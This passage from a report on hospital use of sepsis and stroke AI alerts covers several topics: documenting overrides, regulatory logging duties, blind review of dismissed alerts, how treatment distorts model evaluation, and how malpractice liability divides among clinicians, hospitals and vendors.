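Staff can record a coded reason with one tap, and the codes can show, for example, that half the dismissals on a ward concern patients already on treatment. Written explanations take longer. At Michigan's rates, staff across the hospital would see about 22 false flags per 12-hour shift, and writing a two-minute note for each would take about 44 minutes in total, much of it spent on patients who were plainly well.

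The risk of defensive notes is a more serious objection, because they can harm the next patient encounter. "Sepsis considered and excluded" protects the doctor better than "I think the fast rhythm explains this", but it expresses more certainty than anyone has at the bedside and discourages colleagues from reconsidering the diagnosis. The form's wording can help, since a box headed "What would change your mind?" is more likely to get an answer like Dr B's than one headed "Justify override".

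A hospital could reasonably require a written note in addition to the coded reason only when a clinician has examined an unwell patient and decided on another explanation, or has declined part of the treatment. A nurse who dismisses an alert because of a faulty reading would only need to enter the code. If the patient needs treatment, the note should always come afterwards.

### What US medical boards and accreditors expect

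The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the authorities that license and discipline US physicians. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) advises that a physician who departs from an AI recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. A physician who follows a recommendation should also be able to give a rationale. Simply following it may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. In both cases, the record should show how the physician used the output.

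A hospital should ask for about the same amount of documentation whether a physician confirms or dismisses an alert. Dr C's note on confirming the alert, for example, is about as long as Dr B's on dismissing it. Many hospitals will read the documentation rule as applying only to dismissals, which would make confirming an alert the easier choice.

FSMB's guidance fits treatment advice better than it fits alerts. FSMB expects doctors to disagree with a recommendation generally because following it would not uphold the standard of care. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert and finds another cause for the patient's fast pulse has investigated the alert, not refused a treatment. Writing in the note that following the alert "would not uphold the standard of care" would give the next doctor no useful information.

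FSMB also expects physicians to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the software reached its output, even when the algorithm is too complex to explain step by step. If the model combines many decision trees, a doctor can base that interpretation only on the readings on the screen, which is another reason to log what it displayed.

The document is non-binding guidance for state boards, and it covers physicians but not nurses. It reports that inadequate medical records were a basis for 6% of disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019. That figure is easy to misuse because it includes poor record-keeping of every kind.

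Accreditors have focused on hospitals' systems for overseeing AI. In 2025 the Joint Commission published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (RUAIH) with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops best practices for medical AI with hospitals, companies and patient groups. The guidance recommends that hospitals name who monitors each tool, test its performance regularly, build a dashboard, and report adverse events to leadership and vendors. It also recommends checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, but sets no rule for documenting individual overrides.

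The guidance also tells hospitals to treat harm or near misses involving AI like any other patient safety event. Its examples include unsafe recommendations and a large drop in performance after an update. Staff should enter these events in the hospital's incident system. The hospital should share de-identified details through a patient safety organisation where appropriate, and report the events through the FDA's channels if the product is a regulated device. A sepsis alert that stops firing after a software update would qualify, even if nurses caught every case.

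In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Its executives told Healthcare Dive that a hospital needs some form of registry of its AI products and must track changes to them. They left the details open so that small hospitals could take part. The certification covers how a hospital governs AI and does not approve any product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A vendor therefore can't present a customer's certificate as evidence that a sepsis model works.

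### Keeping logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and let the hospital monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a hospital buying a sepsis alert has to specify which fields to log.

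Under Article 26, hospitals must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* reproduces the wording, which limits the duty to logs under the hospital's control. If the vendor stores the logs on its own servers, a hospital might comply with the law and still be unable to see them. The purchase contract should give the hospital a full copy of the logs in a usable format.

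Six months is also too short to keep alert logs for most purposes. A hospital comparing this winter's alerts with last winter's needs more than a year of data, and complaints may arrive even later. It is simpler and safer to keep the log of each alert for as long as the patient's medical record.

Since the Commission's 2025 proposals, the EU has postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should take advice on which date applies. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before its date without meeting the new duties, until they significantly change the design. A hospital that wants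 good logs before the duties apply has to obtain them by contract.

Technical logs alone may not show that anyone exercised oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and error messages miss many serious failures, which come from unclear roles and poor delegation between people. Such logs omit details like the entry in the example above showing that Dr B accepted the alert from Nurse A. Writing about Article 26, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what they have authority to decide, what triggers their intervention and whom they escalate to.

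### How to run a monthly review

The log can show how often staff dismiss alerts, but only clinicians can judge whether those dismissals were right. A monthly review should sample patients whose alerts staff dismissed, patients whose alerts staff confirmed, and patients who never had an alert.

Reviewers who know that the software raised an alert and that the patient later went to intensive care will find the warning signs obvious. An analyst should therefore prepare each case by ending the record at the time of the alert and removing the score, the alert, the staff's responses and any mention of them in the notes. For a patient without an alert, the record can end at the time of the highest score before treatment began. Two clinicians from another unit then separately decide whether they would test or treat for sepsis at that point, and a third settles any disagreement.

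Reviewers should see the rest of the stay only after answering, and then judge whether the patient had sepsis. Keeping the two judgements apart helps them avoid faulting a sensible decision because the patient later deteriorated, or overlooking a careless one because the patient recovered. A dismissal counts as wrong if the reviewers would have tested or treated at that moment and the clinician did neither. Reviewers might well count Dr B's dismissal as wrong by that standard because she didn't order a lactate, but they should also be able to record that she reasoned carefully and set a time to look again.

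Reviewers need a different sampling method for patients without alerts. At Michigan's rates, about 2% of unflagged patients have sepsis, so a random sample of 40 charts would probably contain one case or none. The hospital should draw most of this sample from unflagged patients who later received antibiotics for suspected sepsis, moved to intensive care or died. It should add about ten unflagged patients at random, because some patients with sepsis are never treated and no other search would find them. Reviewers can use this sample to learn why the software misses cases, but not to estimate how often, because it is weighted towards sick patients.

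### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose a surgical ward and a medical ward each had 120 alerts last month and dismissed 96 of them. The two wards look identical on the hospital's dashboard. Reviewers then read 40 randomly chosen dismissals from each ward and all of the confirmed alerts.

| | Surgical ward | Medical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 120 | 120 |
| Dismissed | 96 (80%) | 96 (80%) |
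| Dismissals reviewed | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong dismissals among those reviewed | 2 (5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Estimated wrong dismissals in the month | 5 | 19 |
| Confirmed alerts | 24 | 24 |
| Confirmed alerts that reviewers agreed with | 18 | 12 |

On the surgical ward, about 23 alerts deserved a response (18 confirmed and 5 wrongly dismissed), and staff dismissed about one in five of these. On the medical ward, about 31 alerts deserved a response, and staff dismissed roughly three in five. The reviewers also judged that half of the medical ward's confirmed alerts were for patients who needed no sepsis tests or treatment. The doctors there were having trouble telling true alerts from false ones, not simply being too sceptical.

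The samples are so small that, if the two wards were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 9% of the time. The hospital can use a control chart, a method from industrial quality control, to decide when a figure is unusual. If 10% of dismissals are normally wrong, the usual upper limit is 10% plus three standard errors. For 40 reviewed dismissals, the standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 40, or 4.7 percentage points, so the limit is about 24% and the medical ward's 20% is below it. For 120 dismissals over three months, the limit drops to about 18%, and a ward still at 20% would exceed it.

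*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions that such charts come from factories, where data are much more uniform than in hospitals. The scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* describes the evidence on monitoring methods in general as sparse. A hospital should treat a crossed limit as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't wait for one if a single case shows an obvious danger.

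In this example, the reviewers check the log and the notes for the eight wrong dismissals. Six happened at night, and in five of those the doctor dismissed the alert from a computer on another floor and left no note. This suggests a staffing problem, because one doctor was covering several wards and never saw the patients. The hospital could route night alerts to a rapid response nurse instead of sending the whole ward on a sepsis course, which would not address the cause. It could then review the same ward again after three months.

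The remedy depends on the pattern of dismissals. If wrong dismissals cluster under the reason "treatment for sepsis has started", the software may be counting antibiotics given for surgery as sepsis treatment. If reviewers agree with nearly every dismissal and most dismissals list the same cause, the threshold or the model needs attention rather than the staff.

If reviewers also read 20 unflagged cases, each ward has 84 charts to review a month. At five minutes per chart for each of two reviewers, this takes 14 hours per ward. Most hospitals will have to take smaller samples and pool them over a quarter, with larger samples only where they suspect a problem.

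Hospitals should avoid ranking individual doctors. A doctor with four reviewed dismissals and one mistake has an error rate of 25%, but four cases are too few for that rate to mean much. If staff expect the results to count against them, they will also write more defensive notes, and reviewers will learn less from them. Before starting a review, the hospital should establish with its lawyers whether a court could obtain the findings.

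### How alerts distort the data used to judge a model

A live alert changes patients' treatment, and therefore the data the hospital later uses to evaluate the alert. A silent run avoids this, but few hospitals will turn off a working alert every year to repeat one.

Effective treatment can make the model look worse. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 40 would develop sepsis if there were no alert. The software flags 120 patients, including 24 of the 40, so its PPV is 20% and its sensitivity is 60%. If staff respond quickly to the alerts and prevent organ failure in six of those 24, the six never meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the hospital's data count their alerts as false. PPV then appears to fall to 15% (18 of 120) and sensitivity to 53% (18 of 34), even though the model hasn't changed.

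Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, measured how large this effect could be, following up a problem their group described in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model that uses health records. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the model's measured AUROC fell sharply, although its predictions stayed the same. In another simulation, where the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and PPV by about 65%, in relative terms. An error of that size would make a true PPV of 20% look like 7%, which might lead a hospital to abandon a good model.

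Their correction needs one more quantity, the alerts' effect on the share of patients who developed sepsis. In the example, that share fell from 4.0% to 3.4%, an effect of −0.6 percentage points. To correct the PPV, the hospital divides this effect by the share of patients flagged and subtracts the result from the observed PPV: 15% − (−0.6% ÷ 0.12) = 20%, the true value. To correct the sensitivity, it divides the share of all patients who developed sepsis without being flagged (1.6%) by the share who would have developed it without the software (3.4% + 0.6%), then subtracts the result from one to get 60%.

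The hospital can't directly observe how the alerts change its sepsis rate, because it never sees what would have happened without them. Ansari and colleagues estimate the effect from treatment rates. If early treatment lowers a patient's risk of sepsis by 20 percentage points on average, and the share of patients who receive it rises from 6% to 9% after launch, then treating the extra 3% of patients lowers the overall sepsis rate by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (0.03 × 20).

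The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how well treatment works. That estimate may be biased, because the patients doctors treat early differ from the rest in ways the record may not capture. The method also assumes that the software makes one prediction per patient and influences staff only through its alerts. A sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes and appears on a patient list meets neither condition. For now, a hospital can use the calculation to see how far its figures might be off, but not to replace them.

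Alerts can also distort the data in the model's favour. In the same example, suppose ten flagged patients have failing organs because of bleeding or heart disease. The alert prompts their doctors to take cultures and give two doses of antibiotics, so these patients now count as sepsis cases in the data. Adding them to the 18 gives 28 apparently correct alerts and a PPV of 23%. The same model could therefore have a PPV of 15% or 23%, depending on how staff responded.

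Wong and colleagues assessed this second bias in their results for Epic's model by comparing the share of patients with sepsis before and after the new version went live. They found no significant difference, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two distortions can offset each other. In the example, the data would show 44 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 40, a small change even though 16 labels are wrong. Their other argument is stronger. All four health systems already had sepsis alerts from version 1, so replacing the model probably changed clinicians' behaviour less than a first launch would have.

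None of the obvious alternatives is entirely satisfactory:

- Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients gives accurate figures, but it is hard to justify once staff depend on the alert.
- Looking only at untreated patients, an approach that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, describe as simple, leaves mostly patients whom nobody thought were ill.
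- Tracking deaths or time to antibiotics shows whether care is improving, but not whether the model is the reason.
- Adding treatment to the model as an input can make matters worse, as Ansari and colleagues point out, because the model may learn that treated patients are high-risk just as treatment is lowering their risk.

The blind review described above avoids part of the problem because reviewers judge each patient on information from before the alert could influence anyone. It is slow and depends on the reviewers' opinions, but for most hospitals it is the best available check on the automatic figures.

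This is less of a problem for stroke software, because a notification can't change whether the artery was blocked at the time of the scan. The remaining risk is that radiologists look harder at flagged scans and so find more of the blockages there. Including unflagged scans in the review corrects for that. Developers are also working on continuous checks. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a monitor for radiology software that signals in real time when confidence in a result is low, and suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after launch.

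### When to retune, suspend or withdraw a model

The decision to keep a model after launch should depend on how patients fare as well as on its PPV. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can be accurate in use and still harm patients, because its predictions help to bring about the outcomes it predicted. Something similar can happen in sepsis data. If a doctor decides because of a low score not to take cultures from a patient who has sepsis, that patient is never counted as a sepsis case, and the low score is counted as correct.

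The triggers below are suggested starting points that no study has tested. Each hospital should set its own before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the software.

| Action | Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retune, or change the threshold | Blind review shows a fall in correct alerts or a rise in missed cases over a full quarter, with no fault in the data | Test the new version silently before switching |
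| Suspend at once | A key input stops arriving, the vendor changes the model without notice, or alerts double within a week without explanation | Tell staff, start manual screening and keep scoring silently |
| Withdraw | After two attempts at repair, patients with sepsis still wait as long for treatment as they did before launch, or the harm from false alerts outweighs the benefit | Remove the alert and keep the logs |

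If the hospital retunes the model on records from after launch, every patient whom the alert saved from organ failure will appear as a false alarm, and the model may learn to give lower scores to the patients it helps most. Records from the silent run, or from units that never had the alert, are safer. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a more thorough solution called prediction under intervention, in which a model estimates what would happen to the patient under a particular treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. This would suit sepsis well in principle, but a hospital can't convert an existing product to work this way.

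Suspending the alert has to be quick, so one named clinician on every shift should have the authority to order it without waiting for a committee. The hospital must tell staff immediately that the alert is off, or some will assume the silence means their patients are safe. Meanwhile, nurses should go back to screening by hand.

Silent scoring during a suspension also gives the hospital data from a period when the software does not influence treatment. If the scores identify patients whom staff were slow to treat, the hospital has a good reason to repair the alert. If staff had already started treating nearly all the patients identified, the hospital can leave the alert off.

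## Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrides the software

A patient who is harmed after a clinician follows or overrides an alert may sue the clinician, the hospital, the vendor or all three. Courts have decided very few such cases, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary negligence law. Under that law, courts compare what the clinician did with what a competent clinician would have done with the information available at the time, whether or not the software turned out to be right.

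### What the patient has to prove

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused her injury. Traditionally, the standard was what reasonable practitioners in the same specialty customarily did. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, explains that a 2024 restatement of US malpractice law instead defines the standard as the care that similar providers regard as competent. Under this newer test, clinicians can't defend poor care by showing that many other providers give equally poor care. Restatements influence US courts but don't bind them.

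The choice of test could greatly affect liability in cases involving alert fatigue. If doctors across the country routinely closed sepsis alerts without seeing the patient, a doctor who did the same could defend herself under the older test but not the newer one.

German law requires much the same proof, but judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In the US, each side hires its own experts and a jury usually decides between them.

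### Four ways a decision can end in harm

The four cases below apply general US negligence principles to patients like those in earlier examples.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia dies even though her doctor followed a true alert and soon gave her antibiotics. A bad outcome isn't negligence in itself, so her family would need to find a fault in the treatment, such as giving her an antibiotic to which she had a recorded allergy. The doctor couldn't excuse that mistake by saying the drug was in the orders that opened with the alert.

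The man with a clot in his lungs has a stronger claim, because his doctor followed a false sepsis alert. The court would ask whether a competent emergency doctor would have considered a clot in a breathless patient five weeks after a knee replacement. The alert helps explain the mistake but does little to excuse it, since the doctor could have asked about recent surgery without knowing anything about the software.

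When a clinician overrides wrong advice, any claim has to rest on something other than the override. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert because the patient is bleeding, and the patient dies of the bleeding, the dispute will be about how quickly the doctor treated it. A correct dismissal is harder to defend if the patient develops sepsis a day later. The family will point to the dismissed alert, and the hospital will need good records to show that the alert was false at the time.

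Clinicians face the greatest risk of liability when they override correct advice. Dr B dismissed an alert for a woman with heart failure, and Dr C diagnosed pneumonia with sepsis three hours later. If the woman had died, experts would argue over whether a competent doctor who found a new irregular heart rhythm and a normal temperature would also have tested for infection. Dr B's examination and plan for a recheck would help her defense, while the lack of a lactate test might count against it. A doctor who had dismissed the same alert from another floor, without examining the patient, would have a much weaker defense.

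Even a careless override creates liability only if it caused the harm. US states generally require the patient to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, though some allow claims for a lost chance of recovery. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a three-hour delay in treating sepsis caused harm, because the evidence of harm is clearest after six hours. In the pooled thrombectomy studies, treating 20 patients an hour sooner meant about one more living independently. On that average alone, an hour's delay probably made no difference to any one patient's independence, so the patient's expert would have to use the patient's own scans to argue that it did in this case.

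### What happens as the tools become customary

Wider use of sepsis alerts might create a duty to examine flagged patients promptly, but it is unlikely to create a duty to treat all of them. At Michigan, only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and no competent doctor would give all eight the full treatment bundle. A doctor who skipped the examination would become harder to defend as more hospitals came to expect it.

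*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) suggests that a hospital's decision not to adopt a new tool could one day be viewed as harmful. That argument would be easier to make for stroke triage software, which has trial evidence of faster treatment, than for a sepsis model whose effect on survival is uncertain.

### Experiments with mock jurors

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which US adults each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She was harmed in every story, so the doctor had either accepted wrong advice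 or rejected correct advice.

The analysis included 1,356 people, who rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults.

| Doctor's decision | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Accepts advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 |
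| Rejects advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejects advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both years, participants were harshest on the doctor who rejected a recommendation for standard care. A jury may see a doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis alert similarly, since prompt testing and antibiotics are standard care for sepsis. But the comparison is imperfect because the doctor in the story refused a treatment, while a doctor who dismisses an alert has usually decided that the patient has a different illness.

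So far, the replication doesn't support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard-care advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, although the two surveys worded the question differently and the later one excluded a larger share of participants.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals as a rough stand-in for court-appointed experts. The doctors were more lenient overall than US laypeople but, like the laypeople, rated accepting standard-care advice (6.03) higher than rejecting it (5.31). Medical experts therefore seem to share some of the public's preference for doctors who follow the software.

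Bernstein and colleagues' 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* is closer to stroke care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest. Researchers randomly assigned them to a version without AI or one of four with it. In the bleeding case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

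Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the software was wrong. Where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they knew the AI's false omission rate (the percentage of its negative results that are wrong). Bernstein says people who know AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

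A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), tested whether the order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI result affects how people judge liability. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag for bleeding, after which the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. Of the participants told that the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told that the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

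An independent first reading seems to offer some protection, but even then more than half the participants blamed the radiologist. Such a reading is also hard to achieve with stroke triage software, because the notification may arrive before the radiologist opens the scan.

None of these experiments tested whether a written explanation protects a clinician, and none involved a sepsis alert. Participants read a short account without hearing opposing experts or debating the verdict with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues add that people might judge decisions made under time pressure differently. The results are good evidence that contradicting correct software can look bad to a jury, but a hospital can't use the percentages to predict a verdict.

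### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them from outside health care. They found that patients struggled when they could show that software had failed but could not identify the design flaw responsible. That is a serious obstacle with a sepsis model, because even an expert may be unable to explain why it gave a particular patient a low score.

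*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a federal case under Virginia law, shows what a patient can achieve by pointing to a specific flaw in the software. A surgeon ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a 25-year-old man with sleep apnoea after a gallbladder operation. The order-entry screen showed a start time of 4:34 that afternoon. But because she had chosen "once" from a menu, the software had moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The actual start time appeared only on a later screen, where she approved 30 orders together without scrolling through the details. The man went without continuous monitoring overnight and suffered brain damage.

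The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. The trial judge dismissed the claim against Cerner, the vendor, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent it back for trial. It held that a jury could find the screens defective even though the software had passed federal certification. It also held that the family didn't have to rule out every other cause, because an injury can have more than one cause under Virginia law. The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts.

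Boranian (2022), in a blog post on drug and device law, notes that a customer had told Cerner in 2009 that a physician's orders were defaulting to the following morning. The appeals court considered this earlier complaint enough to give the company a duty to warn other users. A hospital that reports a fault in writing may therefore help patients elsewhere, and it strengthens its own position if the vendor does nothing.

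A 29-year-old Alabama man died 17 days after a heart screening program gave him normal ultrasound results. His father had died of an inherited heart defect. The man's family sued, and in 2023 the state supreme court rejected the negligence claim against the vendor, in part because interpreting the results was the clinic's job (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, reproduced on FindLaw). The court let a fraud claim proceed because there was evidence that the man had relied on the vendor's marketing.

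The court revived the claim against the doctors because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it, so it did not decide whether relying on the report was negligent. Mello and Guha describe the ruling more broadly, saying the claim went ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the report.

Sepsis verdicts mostly concern what people failed to do. In 2017, a Minnesota jury awarded $20 million to the family of a woman who died after giving birth. The family said a nurse practitioner had ignored laboratory results showing sepsis, according to the Star Tribune's *Twin Cities jury awards $20M in malpractice case for woman who died*. In another US case, described by Capozzola and Terrence, a court found that nurses had breached the standard of care by failing to screen a patient properly for sepsis or recheck abnormal vital signs. A hospital could face the same criticism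 if its nurses stopped screening because they expected the software to do it.

Some US patients must meet a higher standard when they sue over emergency care. Legal Newsline's *Widow loses bid to revive lawsuit over husband's sepsis death* reports a case in which the jury had to decide whether there was "willful and wanton negligence" and found for the defence.

The closest example of an ignored electronic warning is weak evidence. *Electronic Medical Record Error Leads To Accidental Discharge Of Sepsis Patient*, from the Expert Institute, a firm that supplies expert witnesses, describes an anonymous patient whom a US hospital sent home although the record system indicated sepsis. It names no court and gives no outcome. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most US malpractice claims settle privately, so other cases may exist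 that are not public.

### How responsibility divides

Mello uses a hypothetical US case to show how blame could spread. A hospital introduces a sepsis alert that is more accurate than the simple risk calculator its nurses used at the start of each shift. The software issues no alert for Mr Park, whose vital signs are unusual because of his other illnesses and recent surgery. By the time his nurse notices him getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies.

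The nurse would be responsible for her own observations. If she checked the patient as often as a competent nurse would, the missing alert shouldn't make her liable. If she skipped a check because the software hadn't alerted her, that would be a weak defence. US patients sue nurses individually, as in the claim over an unfollowed sepsis protocol in NSO's *Nurse case study*.

The hospital's liability depends on what it did before that night. A lawyer would ask whether it had tested the software on surgical patients, told nurses that the software missed cases, and kept the old screening as a backup. US hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be negligent in choosing, maintaining or staffing a system. Mello and Guha cite *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which a patient accused the hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical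 microscope. The claim went forward as ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice.

The vendor is the hardest of the three to sue in the US. The family would probably need to identify a design defect and, in most states, a reasonable and safer alternative. The vendor would reply that its model was better than the calculator it replaced. Some courts doubt that software is a "product", which can rule out a product liability claim. However, the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *LS&HC Horizons 2023* that this question is far from settled after the Cerner decision.

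Federal law blocks some state injury claims over devices that the FDA has reviewed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court applied that rule to devices with premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route. The sepsis and stroke products described earlier reached the market by less demanding routes, so their makers are less likely to be protected from these claims.

European vendors may be easier to sue. Under Romanian and EU law, a radiologist's liability normally depends on fault, but liability for defective medical equipment may not, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

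### Whether the clinician takes too much of the blame

There is a good argument that clinicians often take the blame for systems they had no time to check. The FDA doubts that clinicians have time to review the basis of an urgent alert, yet US vendors' contracts may assume that they do. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the licence in the Alabama case left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting the results. The vendor chooses the training data and the hospital chooses the alert threshold, but a dismissed alert is recorded under the doctor's name.

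The argument for holding clinicians liable even when they follow an alert is that someone at the bedside must still exercise judgement. A doctor doesn't need to understand the model to notice that a patient is confused and breathing fast, and the model can't use information that nobody has recorded. If the law excused every clinician who followed an alert, clinicians would have less reason to examine the patient, who would then lose the only person able to catch an error in time.

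Radiologists disagree about legal responsibility for harm from AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Liability is divided most fairly when each party is responsible for what it could have controlled. A clinician should be liable for how she examines the patient and acts on what she finds, but not for a model's poor performance in surgical patients if nobody told her about it, or for a missed check when the hospital gave her 25 flagged patients in a shift. A US jury can reach this result by considering the circumstances and the other defendants, but the law doesn't guarantee it. In practice, it is much easier to prove that a doctor clicked "dismiss" than that a model was badly designed.

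### Override logs and defensive compliance

Patients' lawyers can often obtain the audit log in a US lawsuit, and a record that an alert was dismissed before a patient died of sepsis is powerful evidence. Relias Media's *Ignored Red Flags in ED Missed Sepsis Claims* advises emergency staff who disagree with an alert to do more than dismiss it, because they may later need to show that they considered sepsis.

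That is a sound reason to examine the patient and write a short note. But a doctor can also protect herself by confirming every alert. At Michigan's rates, she would order sepsis treatment for about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it. Few of those seven would sue over unneeded antibiotics, while the family of a patient whose sepsis was missed might. Grayson Baird, one of the mock-juror researchers, told Penn State that radiologists face a similar incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients experience anxiety and extra tests as a result.

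No study cited here has measured whether override logs make clinicians more careful or more compliant, and the effect probably depends on how the hospital uses the logs. If reviewers also question confirmed alerts that led to needless treatment, clinicians can't avoid scrutiny by confirming every alert.

The log can also help the clinician. It may show that the alert reached her an hour late, that the score used an old temperature reading, or that she had nine other alerts open at the time. Evidence of that many open alerts would hurt the hospital, which gives it another reason to act on workload figures when they first appear.

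### What a hospital can settle in advance

A hospital should have a written policy for answering alerts. Under a University of Toledo (2023) policy in Ohio, for example, staff, including the unit nurse, receive an alert when screening puts a patient on watch status and the patient has had no lactate test in the past six hours.

The hospital's policy should promise only what staff can do, because investigators will compare staff actions with the policy. In a report on the care of a deteriorating patient, New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner noted that staff had left early-warning charts incomplete and had not always followed the mandatory escalation pathway. If a hospital requires a nurse to see every flagged patient within 15 minutes but its own log shows an average of 40 minutes, it should add staff, raise the alert threshold or change the rule before a lawyer compares the two.

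The policy should also state that nurses keep screening patients without an alert, and that the hospital will defend staff who override the software in good faith. The hospital should keep dated figures on how often its own alerts are wrong. A US judge might not let a jury hear them, but the experiments suggest they could help a clinician considerably.

Contracts between the hospital and the vendor decide which of them pays, but don't normally stop a patient from suing either one. Mello and Guha think US hospitals can bargain for better terms because many AI developers are competing for their business.

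| Issue | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | The vendor pays for errors in the model's output, and the hospital pays for misuse or poor deployment |
| Local settings | Who pays when a patient is missed after the hospital has retuned the model or changed its threshold |
| Known faults | The vendor promptly reports defects and relevant complaints from other customers |
| Evidence | The hospital gets validation results, version history and full logs, including after the contract ends |
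| Disclaimers | The vendor's standard terms of use can't cancel these promises |

The row on local settings deserves the most attention. If a patient with sepsis scores 28 at a hospital that has set its threshold at 30, the two parties will blame each other, disputing whether the vendor's score or the hospital's threshold was at fault. A simple solution is for both to approve the threshold in writing after the silent run and to share the cost of claims from patients who score below it.

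A vendor can keep its promise to pay only if it has enough money or insurance. The family in the Virginia case sought $50 million, and one faulty update could harm patients at many hospitals. If a small company has $5 million of cover for all its customers, a single claim could use it up. The hospital should require a minimum level of cover, ask to see the policy each year, and check whether the limit applies to each claim or to all claims together.

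The hospital should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that its policy covers harm involving AI, including a model the hospital built or retuned itself. Nurses and contracted doctors need the same confirmation, because the hospital's policy may not cover everyone who responds to the software's alerts.
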